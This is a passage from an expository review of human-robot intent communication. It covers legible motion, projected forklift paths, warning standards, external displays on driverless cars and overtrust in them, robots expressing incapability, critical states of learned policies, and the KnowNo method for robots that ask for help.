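Suppose two tables are equally far away, with the robot's target 20° to its left and the other table 20° to its right. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. If the robot heads straight for the target, its similarity to the expected route is 1 and its similarity to the route to the other table is cos 40°, or 0.77. The cost, which the planner tries to minimize, is the similarity to the other route minus the similarity to the expected one, or −0.23. If the robot heads 40° to the left instead, the cost falls to −0.44, so the planner prefers the exaggerated turn. However, the cost is lowest, at −0.68, when the robot heads 90° to the left, which would take it to neither table. The ordinary cost of distance has to prevent this, and Amirian and colleagues say it remains an open question how to balance the two costs. They also found that the planner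 could produce zigzags.

In a test of the planner, 132 people watched videos of a simulated restaurant from a customer's viewpoint and said whether the robot was coming to them or to someone else. Each person saw one planner's motion, in three clips that covered the first three quarters of the route. The legible planner led to significantly more correct answers in the first two clips but not in the third, perhaps because the destination was clearer by then. On a score from 0 to 1 that gave the first clip the most weight, the 95% interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary one. Guessing between the two possible customers would average 0.5.

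Amirian and colleagues also ran the planner on a real Pepper, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body, but only as a laboratory demonstration. The method would probably help less in a warehouse, where a forklift in a narrow aisle has no room to swing out and a worker facing the shelves may not see it.

### Lights and sounds

Lights and sounds need no extra floor space. A sound can also reach someone who is facing away, although it doesn't show them which way the vehicle will go. But people have to know what the signal means. A flashing amber light could mean a turn, a fault or that the vehicle is switched on. In earlier comparisons, people understood blinking lights less well than movement or speech, and they understood a robot's turn signals much better once they had seen the robot turn with the signal on.

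Regular staff can learn such a code in an hour, but a visiting lorry driver can't. If a site buys vehicles from two manufacturers, staff may have to learn two contradictory codes. A vehicle that beeps whenever it moves also causes false alarms, because most of the beeps concern nobody in particular.

### Drawing the path on the floor

A projected path needs less explanation because it appears where the vehicle will be. Chadalavada fitted an ordinary LED projector to an automated forklift. The projector drew a green line along the planned route and white lines around the space the forklift would occupy, over a grid of red squares that stayed still on the floor as the forklift moved.

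Thirteen people walked towards the truck and turned aside when they no longer felt comfortable. Only two had any experience with robots. The truck moved at no more than 0.6 metres per second, driving nearly straight in one test and turning sharply in the other. Participants did each test first without the projection and then with it, and rated the truck from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including communication, reliability and predictability.

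With the projection, the average rating rose by 53% in the straight test and 65% in the turning test. These percentages make the gains look larger than they are, since a rise from 3 to 4.6 on the seven-point scale would count as 53%. A bigger problem is that everyone had already encountered the truck on the same route before the projector was turned on, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

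A laser scanner on the truck recorded how far away people were when they turned aside. The average distance rose from 1.40 to 2.01 metres in the straight test and from 1.45 to 1.81 metres in the turning test, and both increases were statistically significant. If someone walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a truck moving at 0.6, the gap closes at 2 metres per second, so the increase in the straight test would lengthen the time left before they met from 0.7 seconds to about 1 second.

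People kept further from the truck when they could see its path, though Chadalavada had expected them to come closer. He suggests that they did so because they could plan ahead, and the recorded tracks show smoother detours with the projection on. People may also have avoided stepping on the lit patch. The distance is a poor measure of trust, because a person might keep well clear of even a truck she trusts.

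Other experiments give some support to the idea that people plan ahead. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) reports that Watanabe and colleagues found that people walking near a robot with a projected path chose not to stop and moved towards the wall earlier. In *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot* (2014), a robot projected arrows and a simplified map, and the researchers asked people what they thought it would do. Chadalavada's scanner data are more useful for safety because they record what people did.

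### Comparing the truck with a person

In a second study, Chadalavada had 14 people encounter another person, then the truck without its projection, then the truck with it. The encounters took place in a corridor and at a junction where a sliding door blocked part of the view. After each one, participants rated the same five qualities, this time from 0 to 7.

With the projection on, the truck was rated about the same as a person for communication but lower for reliability, by 1.0 point in the corridor and 1.6 at the junction. Chadalavada concludes that the truck came close to human performance but that people were still hesitant about it. However, 14 people were too few to show that the truck and the person were equally clear. In the corridor, the confidence interval for the difference in communication ratings ran from about 1.5 points in one direction to 1.2 in the other.

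The projection also changed between the two studies. In the first, green marked the line the truck would follow. In the second, the route was white, a green area showed where the truck would slow down for a person, and a red area showed where it would make an emergency stop. A worker who had learned the first version might have mistaken the green area for the route. Since the colours changed meaning within one research project, they could also differ between manufacturers, so a common code would be useful.

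### When the projected path changes

In the second version, the green area covered the space the truck would need over the next five seconds, and the red area covered the space it would need over the next two. At 0.6 metres per second on a straight route, the areas reached 3 metres and 1.2 metres ahead. When someone stepped into the green area, the truck slowed to 0.05 metres per second. Five seconds of travel then took up only 0.25 metres, so the green area shrank away from the person who had just entered it. Chadalavada meant the shrinking to show that the truck was getting closer, but a worker could easily think it meant she had more room.

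A change of route could be worse. Suppose a worker sees the projected path pass to her left and steps to the right. The truck detects her, plans a new route around where she was standing, and projects a path to the right. She would have been safer if she had ignored the projection. A designer can reduce this risk by showing only the part of the route that the truck will keep to unless it has to stop. That part has to be long enough for a person to notice it and move. If this takes two seconds, a truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second would need a fixed path of at least 3 metres. The system would also have to predict people's movements to keep that path clear of anyone likely to walk into it.

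*Bi-directional navigation intent communication using spatial augmented reality and eye-tracking glasses* (2020), on which Chadalavada also worked, studied people's gaze as a clue to where they will walk. The researchers had an automated forklift project various patterns, tracked where people walked and looked, and then interviewed them. People looked mainly at the side of the truck on which they later passed. A truck that received this gaze data could choose the other side before projecting its route. The researchers propose eye-tracking glasses as safety equipment, although this would not make visitors without them easier to predict.

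*Communicating robot intentions* describes a MiR100, a small commercial transport robot, fitted with a depth camera and a projector. The robot uses the camera to predict where people will walk and adjusts its route accordingly, and the projector shows them that route.

### A busy aisle

Projected paths may become unclear when three of them overlap, even if one alone is clear. Sonawani, Zhou and Amor (2023), in *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues*, point out that it was unclear which kinds of visual signal help people and whether combining them adds to mental strain. Some evidence suggests that a signal can help people with one vehicle without improving their understanding of everything around them. In *Explorative study for application of spatial augmented reality*, a thesis on factory vehicles, people who saw arrows projected ahead of a vehicle felt safer and were far more likely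 to respond to it as intended, but their situation awareness (their understanding of what was going on around them) improved in only some of the scenarios.

None of these experiments followed workers through months of ordinary shifts, and Chadalavada left testing in an industrial environment for future work. Someone who passes the same truck forty times a day may stop noticing its projection, or may rely on it so much that she steps in front of the truck when the projector fails. A manufacturer that claims its signals make a warehouse safer would need to compare records of collisions and near misses with and without them, because ratings after a few encounters can't show that. Safety claims about humanoid robots would need the same evidence. These robots could turn their heads or point before moving, but we can't infer from forklift experiments whether workers would notice.

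### Headsets

A headset can show a path that can't be drawn on the floor. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, designed displays for robots that can't gesture or look at people, and tested them with a flying robot. One display, NavPoints, marked the places where the robot would fly next. Another showed an arrow that flew ahead of the robot and left a line for it to follow. A third covered the robot with a large virtual eye (described in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*). The eye looked at the robot's current destination until the robot came within a set distance, then turned towards the next one. At least one participant found it unnerving.

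Wei's seminar slides, *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, describe the experiment. The 60 participants were divided equally among four displays and a comparison group with no display, 12 to each, and did a task while the robot flew nearby. NavPoints, the arrow and the eye all made people significantly more efficient than the comparison group, and NavPoints made the robot's movements clearest. An explicit route therefore seems to have worked better than an imitation of human gaze.

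The comparison group also wore headsets. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the graphics, but the experiment therefore doesn't show whether a worker is better off with a headset than without one. A headset is uncomfortable over a long shift and may narrow the wearer's view. Chadalavada used a projector because he considered headsets infeasible in industrial environments. Anyone who walks through without a headset gets no warning, so a site that relied on headsets would still need another kind of signal.

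The case for headsets is stronger where workers can't see the hazard, because a projector or flashing light would do little to warn someone of a machine behind them. Gadd and Levay (2026), in *Heads Up! Guiding Attention to Moving Physical Hazards in 3D Space*, cite a World Steel Association report that attributes roughly half of the steel industry's deaths to causes in which attention plays a large part. Their system combines radio tracking with a headset to direct people's attention to moving objects outside their view, using either an arrow that points to the object or a small overhead map.

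### Warnings under ISO 3691-4

ISO 3691-4, the main international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers mobile robots as well as automated forklifts. The final draft of its 2023 edition excludes hazards from trucks intended for public areas, so a restaurant robot would need to meet other requirements.

The standard relies mainly on the truck detecting people and stopping. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition, explains when a site needs additional warnings. A truck can travel at its rated speed without floor markings if it has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead and its detection system is active. If the detection system is muted, the limit drops to 0.3 metres per second and the site must have floor markings or extra warnings. A painted area would meet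 this requirement but wouldn't show workers where a particular truck was about to go.

The current edition, ISO (2023), has a separate clause on warning systems and lists warning signs among the markings on a truck. Warnings remain important even when the detection system works, because the stopping requirement doesn't cover everyone. According to TÜV Rheinland, the truck must stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person, but people who approach it or step sideways into its path are outside the standard's scope. These people would benefit most from seeing the truck's path in advance.

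According to ISO (2026), a draft of the standard's next edition reached the enquiry stage on 8 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, published its version of the draft, *BS EN ISO 3691-4 Industrial trucks* (2026), on 17 June.

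## Driverless cars that signal to pedestrians

Employers can teach warehouse staff what a forklift's lights mean, but a driverless car on a public road encounters people without that training, including children, tourists and people looking at their phones. Pedestrians decide whether to cross mainly by how far away the car is, how fast it is going and whether it is slowing down.

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 3 seconds to cross a lane 4.2 metres wide. A car at 48 km/h covers 40 metres in that time. If the car is closer than that when she starts to cross, she needs it to brake, and braking is hard to see at first. One second after the car starts to brake gently, at 2.24 metres per second squared, it has slowed to 40 km/h but is only 1.1 metres behind where it would have been without braking. After two seconds, the difference is 4.5 metres.

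Drivers and pedestrians can also look at each other, nod or wave, but Lee and colleagues (2021) found that road users rarely did so to show whether they meant to cross, as de Winter and Dodou report in *External human–machine interfaces* (2022). Pedestrians often can't see the driver anyway, because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen.

### A car with no visible driver

The US Department of Transportation advises pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers to be sure they have been seen. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied how people respond when a car seems to have no driver. California required self-driving test cars to have a person in the driver's seat, so the researchers disguised the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat. He looked out through see-through fabric over his face and steered from the bottom of the wheel. Fake sensors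 and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" made the car look self-driving.

The researchers filmed 67 people meeting the car on the Stanford campus, 49 at a car park exit, where pedestrians had right of way, and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

Nearly everyone crossed as usual, and only two people clearly tried to avoid walking in front of the car. Both encountered it on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again just as people were about to cross. These two looked for a driver to clear up the confusion, and some others hesitated or slowed down. Most people were forgiving, and one said they would have reacted much worse to a human driver who did the same.

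Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers might not need special lights or a robotic face to replace the driver's gaze, although they suggested warnings for people who come too close. The study had no ordinary car for comparison, and cars leaving the car park had to stop anyway, so pedestrians needed little information from a driver. The study is fairly good evidence that an empty driver's seat doesn't keep people from crossing at a slow, familiar spot, but it offers little evidence about faster roads where the car might not stop.

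Some people treat a car that looks empty much as they would a driver. In *I, AV*, a hidden-driver study by Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023), pedestrians gestured to the car, apparently to show that they wanted to cross or to thank it. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to study how pedestrians interact with a driverless car that has humanlike displays.

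### What a display can show

Carmakers began to exhibit concept cars with external displays around 2015. Researchers usually call these displays external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 designs that had appeared by mid-2019. The designs include strips of light, words, smiles and moving eyes, but a more important difference is the information they give pedestrians.

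| Information | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | A turquoise lamp | Gives no clue whether the car will stop |
| What the car is about to do | A light that pulses when the car gives way | People have to learn the code |
| What the car has detected | The words I SEE YOU | A car can detect someone without stopping for her |
| What other traffic is doing | A parked car that warns of a vehicle hidden behind it | Depends on good information about the other vehicle |
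| What the pedestrian should do | The word WALK | The car doesn't control the other traffic |

Instructions to pedestrians, such as WALK, are the most disputed signals. Human-factors experts and 2018 ISO guidance advise against them, partly because a pedestrian who obeys one car's signal could step in front of another car. Defenders reply that traffic lights also instruct people, and that a car could wait to show WALK until it had established that crossing was safe. But a driverless car can't stop traffic in other lanes as a traffic light does, so it would have to predict what the human driver in the next lane was going to do.

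A display of the car's own intention avoids this problem only if people realize that it refers to the car. De Winter and Dodou cite studies in which people disagreed about whether the word GO, an arrow or a red lamp was an order to them or showed what the car would do. Words also take more attention to read than a simple light, and some pedestrians won't know the language.

### Deciding sooner

De Winter and Dodou illustrate the main benefit of displays with a 2019 virtual-reality experiment that de Winter worked on. Its 28 participants stood at a virtual kerb and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 50 km/h. Most drove past, but some started braking 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres short of the participant. Some cars had no display, and the others had a front brake light, a moving strip of lights, a smile or the word WALK. On the cars that stopped,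 the display changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away, respectively before, at or after the start of braking.

Over the 8.4 seconds in which a stopping car approached and stood still, participants felt safe for 65% of the time without a display and about 75% with one, a difference of roughly 0.8 seconds. When the car was 20 metres away, at most 5 of the 28 participants held the button to show they felt safe if there was no display, compared with 11 to 20 if a display had already changed. The benefit was greatest when the display changed before the car braked. Displays didn't make people feel safer in front of cars that kept going. When participants ranked the options, 23 of the 28 put having no display last.

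Participants understood WALK from the first encounter. The other designs took practice, but after nine encounters people responded to them about as well as to WALK. Pedestrians on a real street would get this practice only if different makes of car used the same signal. The displays in this experiment were always correct, and participants only had to press a button, so we can't infer from the 0.8-second gain how people would behave if a display could be wrong.

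### When the display is wrong

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people cross a virtual street 12 times each. A car approached at 30 km/h with a display that showed either a green walking figure, meaning it would stop, or a yellow hand, meaning it would not. For half the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Some saw the green figure on a car that kept going, and others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

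All nine participants waited. Those who saw the yellow hand stayed on the pavement even though the car had stopped completely, so they gave the display more weight than the braking. Those who saw the green figure also waited, so nobody in this experiment stepped in front of a car because of a false signal.

Holländer and colleagues infer overtrust from other results. Participants' trust in the display was high from the start, fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Seven of the nine people who had seen the fault later said the car had behaved as they expected, and nobody reported a mistake to the experimenter. The researchers also report that the two groups differed significantly in how safe they felt and how confident they were in the car. However, the group that saw the fault gave the higher average ratings (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5 for safety), so this comparison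 doesn't show that the fault did lasting damage.

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) provides much stronger evidence of overtrust, because its participants walked into the road. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room with a street projected on its walls. The car approached at 48 km/h, and a white band of light around it pulsed most of the times it gave way. For one group, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after.

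The light was accurate the first 18 times it came on. The 19th time, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car didn't slow down. By the time the car passed, 35% of participants were on the road, some of them more than a metre into it, where the car would have hit them. The researchers had already excluded people who regularly walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping. Position traces show that many of the participants on the road had started walking as soon as the light came on.

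This result doesn't contradict Holländer's. Only four or five of his participants saw a green figure on a car that kept going. If each had a 35% chance of stepping out, the chance that none of them did would still be 12 to 18%.

The formula for checking the dishwasher shows why relying on the light alone was a mistake. Waiting to see the car slow down takes about a second. Even if being hit lost a person only a day, skipping that check would save time on average only if the light was wrong less than once in 86,400 times. Eighteen correct signals are far too few to establish this, since a light that was wrong 15% of the time would have about a 5% chance of being right 18 times in a row. But the consent form had told participants what the light meant, and they knew that the car couldn't hurt them, so a smaller proportion might step out on a real street.

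Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to cause more mistakes because it came on before the car visibly braked. The groups didn't differ significantly when the light first failed. When it failed again after another 12 trials, some people in the late-light group were on the road as the car passed, but nobody in the early-light group was. The researchers speculate that people who had the early light learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. People who had the late light had less opportunity to learn this because they usually saw the light and the braking together. Trust recovered quickly in both groups after the first failure, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the difference.

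### Is clear braking enough?

Moore and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that pedestrians can already learn what they need to know from a car's movement. De Winter and Dodou report that Moore and colleagues found people usually crossed without noticing the features of the automated car and hardly changed how they walked, even when the driver's seat was empty. This agrees with the ghost-driver study. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) objects that displays may not be worth their cost, because they shorten a crossing by only about a second.

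A car can also make its intention to stop clearer by braking earlier and stopping farther from the pedestrian. If a car begins to brake 43 metres away and stops 3 metres short, after one second it is 1.1 metres behind where it would have been without braking. If it starts 10 metres earlier but stops in the same place, it can brake more gently, and after one second it is only 0.9 metres behind. The pedestrian has longer to watch the car slow down, but the slowing is less noticeable. If the car starts 10 metres earlier and brakes as firmly as before, it stops 13 metres short, which makes its intention much clearer but uses more road and may annoy the driver behind.

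Supporters of displays reply that movement shows only what a car has already begun to do, while a display could show what a driverless car plans to do before it brakes. Movement can also mislead people. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis by Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) of 56 crashes at European intersections in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming the driver had seen them and would adjust. A display might have helped some of these people, but so might a car that reliably detected them and slowed down.

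Unusual movements are no easier to interpret than unfamiliar lights. Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. People were slightly more likely to expect the car to stop when it moved towards the pedestrian. Few understood the movement, and many thought the car was avoiding the pedestrian or malfunctioning. People have also misread a car that creeps forward.

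Eye contact matters more than Moore and colleagues suggest, at least in some places. Uttley and colleagues (2020) found that pedestrians in a car park looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022), eye contact made people noticeably more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It made no difference when the car was far away, and it wasn't enough to get people to cross in front of a car that was driving off.

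The case for a display is therefore strongest when a car is close and slow and could still either stop or go. The pedestrians at Stanford hesitated in this situation, when the car moved off again after stopping. A display's errors would do the most harm at higher speeds, where it may persuade people to step out before they can see whether the car is braking. A designer could keep the light off until the car had slowed noticeably. This would lose much of the time saved in the 2019 experiment, and the late group in Kaleefathullah's study shows that it wouldn't prevent every mistake.

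### Several people reading one message

Most experiments have one pedestrian and one car. But on a busy street, everyone in front of the car can see its display, including people the message isn't meant for.

Suppose a car slows gently from 48 km/h for a woman at a crossing and stops 3 metres short of her. A man is waiting at the kerb 20 metres before the crossing, and the car will still be doing about 31 km/h when it passes him. If its display shows WALK, he may take this as permission to step out. A light that means "this car is stopping" is accurate and less likely to be taken as permission, but he could still misunderstand where the car will stop. Kaleefathullah and colleagues designed their failure trials with this kind of case in mind, so a display could cause the same mistake on the road without any technical fault. They recommend teaching pedestrians that a signal may be meant for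 somebody else.

Designers have tried to aim messages at particular people, for instance with augmented-reality glasses, but de Winter and Dodou consider the problem unresolved. Two cars could also give one pedestrian different messages. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with crossing multi-lane streets. Cyclists may need signals they can see from the side or behind. *eHMI for All* (2026) tests external communication with cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians.

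### Trials in real traffic

Pedestrians on a real street have other things to look at, so they may miss a car's display. Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tested a light strip in a busy urban area, and people often didn't notice it, though most of those interviewed liked the idea. Shutko and colleagues (2018) found that pedestrians didn't look at a car more often when it had a display. Kaleefathullah's team made their light brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests, so their experiment measures how people respond to a light they notice but doesn't tell us how often they would notice one.

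In the longest trial that de Winter and Dodou describe, 102 vehicles at an airport had front brake lights for three and a half months. Monzel and colleagues (2021) then questioned 197 staff who had encountered them. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), the average was 3.35 for positive experiences and 1.99 for negative ones. In Forke and colleagues' (2021) trial of an automated shuttle, 17 of 30 people thought its external signals were necessary, 8 thought them helpful but not necessary, and 5 saw no need. Only 16 said that the signals made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. Like the ratings of the forklift's projector, these opinions are not evidence that anyone was safer.

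### Turquoise marker lamps

The signal with the clearest route onto public roads shows only that the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz developed turquoise marker lamps for DRIVE PILOT, an SAE Level 3 system, which drives in limited conditions and lets the driver do something else until it prompts them to take over. The lamps are in the front and rear lights and the door mirrors, and they stay on while the system is active.

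In the United States, the rules vary by state. Electrek's *If you see a Mercedes EQS with turquoise lights, it's driving itself* (2023) reports that California and Nevada approved Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps, which show that a car is driving itself, in December 2023. According to Mercedes-Benz, the California permit covers testing on freeways. The Nevada permit allows the lamps on production EQS and S-Class cars from the 2026 model year and lasts until the law changes. In Germany, the company needed a special exemption.

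Turquoise appears in SAE J3134, a document on lamps for automated vehicles from the American engineering body SAE. Mercedes-Benz says the colour is also included in standards or drafts from China and from UNECE, the United Nations body whose vehicle regulations apply across Europe.

The lamps help police tell whether a driver using a phone is breaking the law. They are much less useful to pedestrians. Few people cross freeways on foot, and on a city street the lamps would look the same whether or not the car was about to stop. A robotaxi with no human driver would keep them lit for the whole journey.

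Knowing that a car is driving itself may make people less careful. In a study by Faas and colleagues (2020), cited by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, some pedestrians worried that a lamp showing the driving mode would lead people to trust the car too much and pay less attention to it. The lamp's colour could add to this problem, because people can confuse some shades of cyan with green.

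## Robots that show what they cannot do

People who work with a robot or supervise one need to know which tasks it cannot do, as well as what it is about to do. Its past successes can mislead them. For example, watching an arm lift ten mugs doesn't show them that a full kettle is too heavy for it. Designers can make the robot act out its failure, show people beforehand how it behaves in difficult situations, or have it ask for help or state its limits aloud. Any of these might help people rely on the robot when they should, or might only make them trust it less.

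### Acting out a failed lift

When a robot fails at a task, there may be little to see. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the arm reaches it, closes the gripper and stops. Someone watching can't tell whether the robot is stuck, waiting for permission or out of battery. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a planner that moves the rest of the robot to show what it was trying to do and why it can't. Unlike the legible motion described earlier, which makes a goal clear on the way to achieving it, this motion shows a goal the robot won't achieve.

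The planner uses two positions of the gripper: x_f, where it gets stuck, and x_d, where it would have ended up. It then looks for an attempt ξ, a series of robot postures from ξ_0 to ξ_T, that minimizes

c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ_(t+1) − ξ_t‖²

on condition that the gripper stays at x_f and the robot doesn't collide with anything. The cost c is lower the more the attempt resembles the successful motion. The second term penalizes jerky movement, and λ sets how much that matters.

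"Resembles" could be defined in several ways when the gripper can't move. Kwon and colleagues tried copying the change in the robot's joint positions, but this made the elbow drop when the robot was supposed to be lifting. They also tried moving each part of the arm as it would move in a successful attempt, but this made the robot swing to the left when it was supposed to be pushing a shelf. In the version they chose, the elbow, shoulder and base copy the movement that the *gripper* would have made, so the elbow rises when the robot can't lift a cup, and the whole robot moves forward when it can't push a shelf.

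For each of these parts, the planner compares its movement v with the gripper's missing movement w, using

d(v, w) = −‖v‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between them. A lower value is better, so the formula rewards movements that are large and in the right direction. Suppose the gripper should have risen 10 cm, and the elbow can either rise 5 cm straight up or swing 20 cm at 60° to the vertical. If k is 1, these score −50 and −100, so the planner picks the sideways swing. If k is 3, they score −50 and −25, and it picks the smaller but clearer movement. Kwon and colleagues used k = 3 in their user studies.

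In a study of timing with 60 people, 58% gave their top ranking to a fast attempt followed by a slower return. Another 60 people found three attempts clearer than one. The planner takes between half a second and a few seconds, so a robot could use it as soon as it detected that it was stuck.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the planned attempt. The others saw the robot back away from the point of failure and return to it, with the same timing and number of repetitions. When participants ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the planned attempt put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. The benefit was greatest for the pushing tasks, probably because a hand on a shelf could mean many things, while a hand around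 a cup already suggests lifting.

Participants also ranked five possible causes of the failure. The correct cause had an average rank of 1.98 with the planned attempt and 3.02 with the repeated failure. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so people seem to have learned almost nothing about the cause from the repeated failure. The planned attempt left some doubt, but one of the other causes, that the robot wasn't strong enough, is hard to tell apart from the cup being too heavy.

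After seeing both versions, participants rated the robot that made the planned attempt as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and they were more willing to help it. Both robots had failed at the same task, so greater capability can't explain the higher trust. That trust could still be justified if people work better with a robot whose limits they understand. To find out, researchers would have to test what people had learned, for example by asking them whether the robot could lift a lighter cup.

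The method covers only tasks in which the gripper can't move the rest of the way to its goal. It can't show that a robot is unable to grasp an object or doesn't recognize it.

### Situations in which the choice of action matters

A robot that acts out its failure informs people only after it has reached its limit. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted to inform people before they used the robot. They studied robots controlled by a learned policy, a neural network that chooses an action for each situation, or state. Nobody can check what such a policy would do in every state, but in most states the choice hardly matters. A car on an empty road can drift slightly without consequence, but if the car in front brakes hard, the next action matters a great deal. They call this a critical state.

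To find these states, they use Q(s, a), the policy's learned estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A state is critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of possible actions and t is a threshold. The left-hand side is the difference between the best action and the average action. Suppose a car has three possible steering actions, with estimated rewards of 10, 9.5 and 9 on an open road. The best is only 0.5 above the average. With a stationary lorry ahead, the estimates might be 10, −5 and −20, and the difference would be 15. A threshold of 5 would select the lorry and leave out the open road.

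Another rule selects as critical the states in which the policy's choice of action is least random, but Huang and colleagues found the reward estimates more reliable. They trained their policies to act as randomly as possible without giving up too much reward, because an ordinary policy may strongly favor one action in each state, which would make every state look critical.

The estimates are the policy's own, so errors in them can show a supervisor what it hasn't learned. If a driving policy hasn't learned the importance of stopping for people who cross away from a crosswalk, its critical states will include no such scenes. A supervisor who notices that these scenes are missing will know to take over when someone steps off the kerb, but she has to notice this from a set of examples that all look fine.

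An experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong suggests that it is difficult to show people what a robot cannot do. In Pong, a state is critical when the ball has almost reached the player's paddle. Huang and colleagues chose sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one kind of error, to show people how a policy (the program that moves the paddle) would act. People trusted the policy much less if one example showed the paddle making the wrong move. If a kind of critical state was missing, their trust didn't fall significantly, and there was only weak evidence that they would take control more often (p = 0.11). Some people were also too cautious. Almost half of those who had seen only correct examples would have taken control in a critical state similar to one that the policy had just handled correctly.

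### Telling a better driver from a worse one

The main experiment used two policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. One was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other was trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Their overall crash rates were similar, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle.

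Sixty people were each introduced to both policies. One group saw ten critical states per policy. The researchers chose these by recording 10,000 time steps of driving, sorting the most critical 10% into ten clusters of similar states and picking the most critical state from each. The other groups saw either a one-minute video of each policy driving or its actions in randomly chosen states. Everyone then looked at the same traffic scenes and rated how likely they would be to take control.

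People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no reliable difference. Trust ratings followed the same pattern as these decisions, but the differences were not significant, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the benefit.

In Lee and See's terms, this is good evidence that seeing critical states improves resolution, because people's reliance varied with the quality of the policy, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration. People who saw the critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy, which could be a mistake with the worse one. The statistical test combined seven critical scenes, and Huang and colleagues name only two in which the worse policy failed and the better one succeeded, so we can't tell whether people would have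 stepped in at the right moments. Participants also judged pictures at their own pace, while a real driver might have a second or two.

Huang and colleagues think the main drawback is the burden on the user, who has to know the task well and infer from ten examples how the policy will act in every other situation. They also leave open what to do about a policy that drives well in testing but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect it will fail in unfamiliar situations, so a supervisor should be wary of it despite its test results.

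### Asking when more than one option survives

A robot that asks for help spares the supervisor some of this work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a large language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The program then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question, and the probability the model assigns to each option's letter becomes that option's score.

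KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the scores, ignoring the fifth option, are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. With scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, it would go ahead without asking.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. The engineers collect 400 example scenarios, mark the correct step in each and record the score the model gave it. If they want the correct step to be included in the set at least 85% of the time, they multiply 401 by 0.85 and round up to 341. They then choose the highest threshold that the correct step's score reached in at least 341 of the 400 examples.

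This works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples. The score of its correct step is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it reaches the threshold is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. An unlucky set of examples could still produce a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore lower the threshold, which keeps more options, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this means calibrating for a miss rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

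The scores can be inaccurate, so an option that passes a threshold of 0.25 may have less than a 25% chance of being right. The guarantee still holds, but the robot will ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, 87% of the plans were still correct, but the robot needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the PaLM 2 model they used in most of their tests.

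For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest score that any correct step received. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence, so small risks at each step don't add up to a large one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

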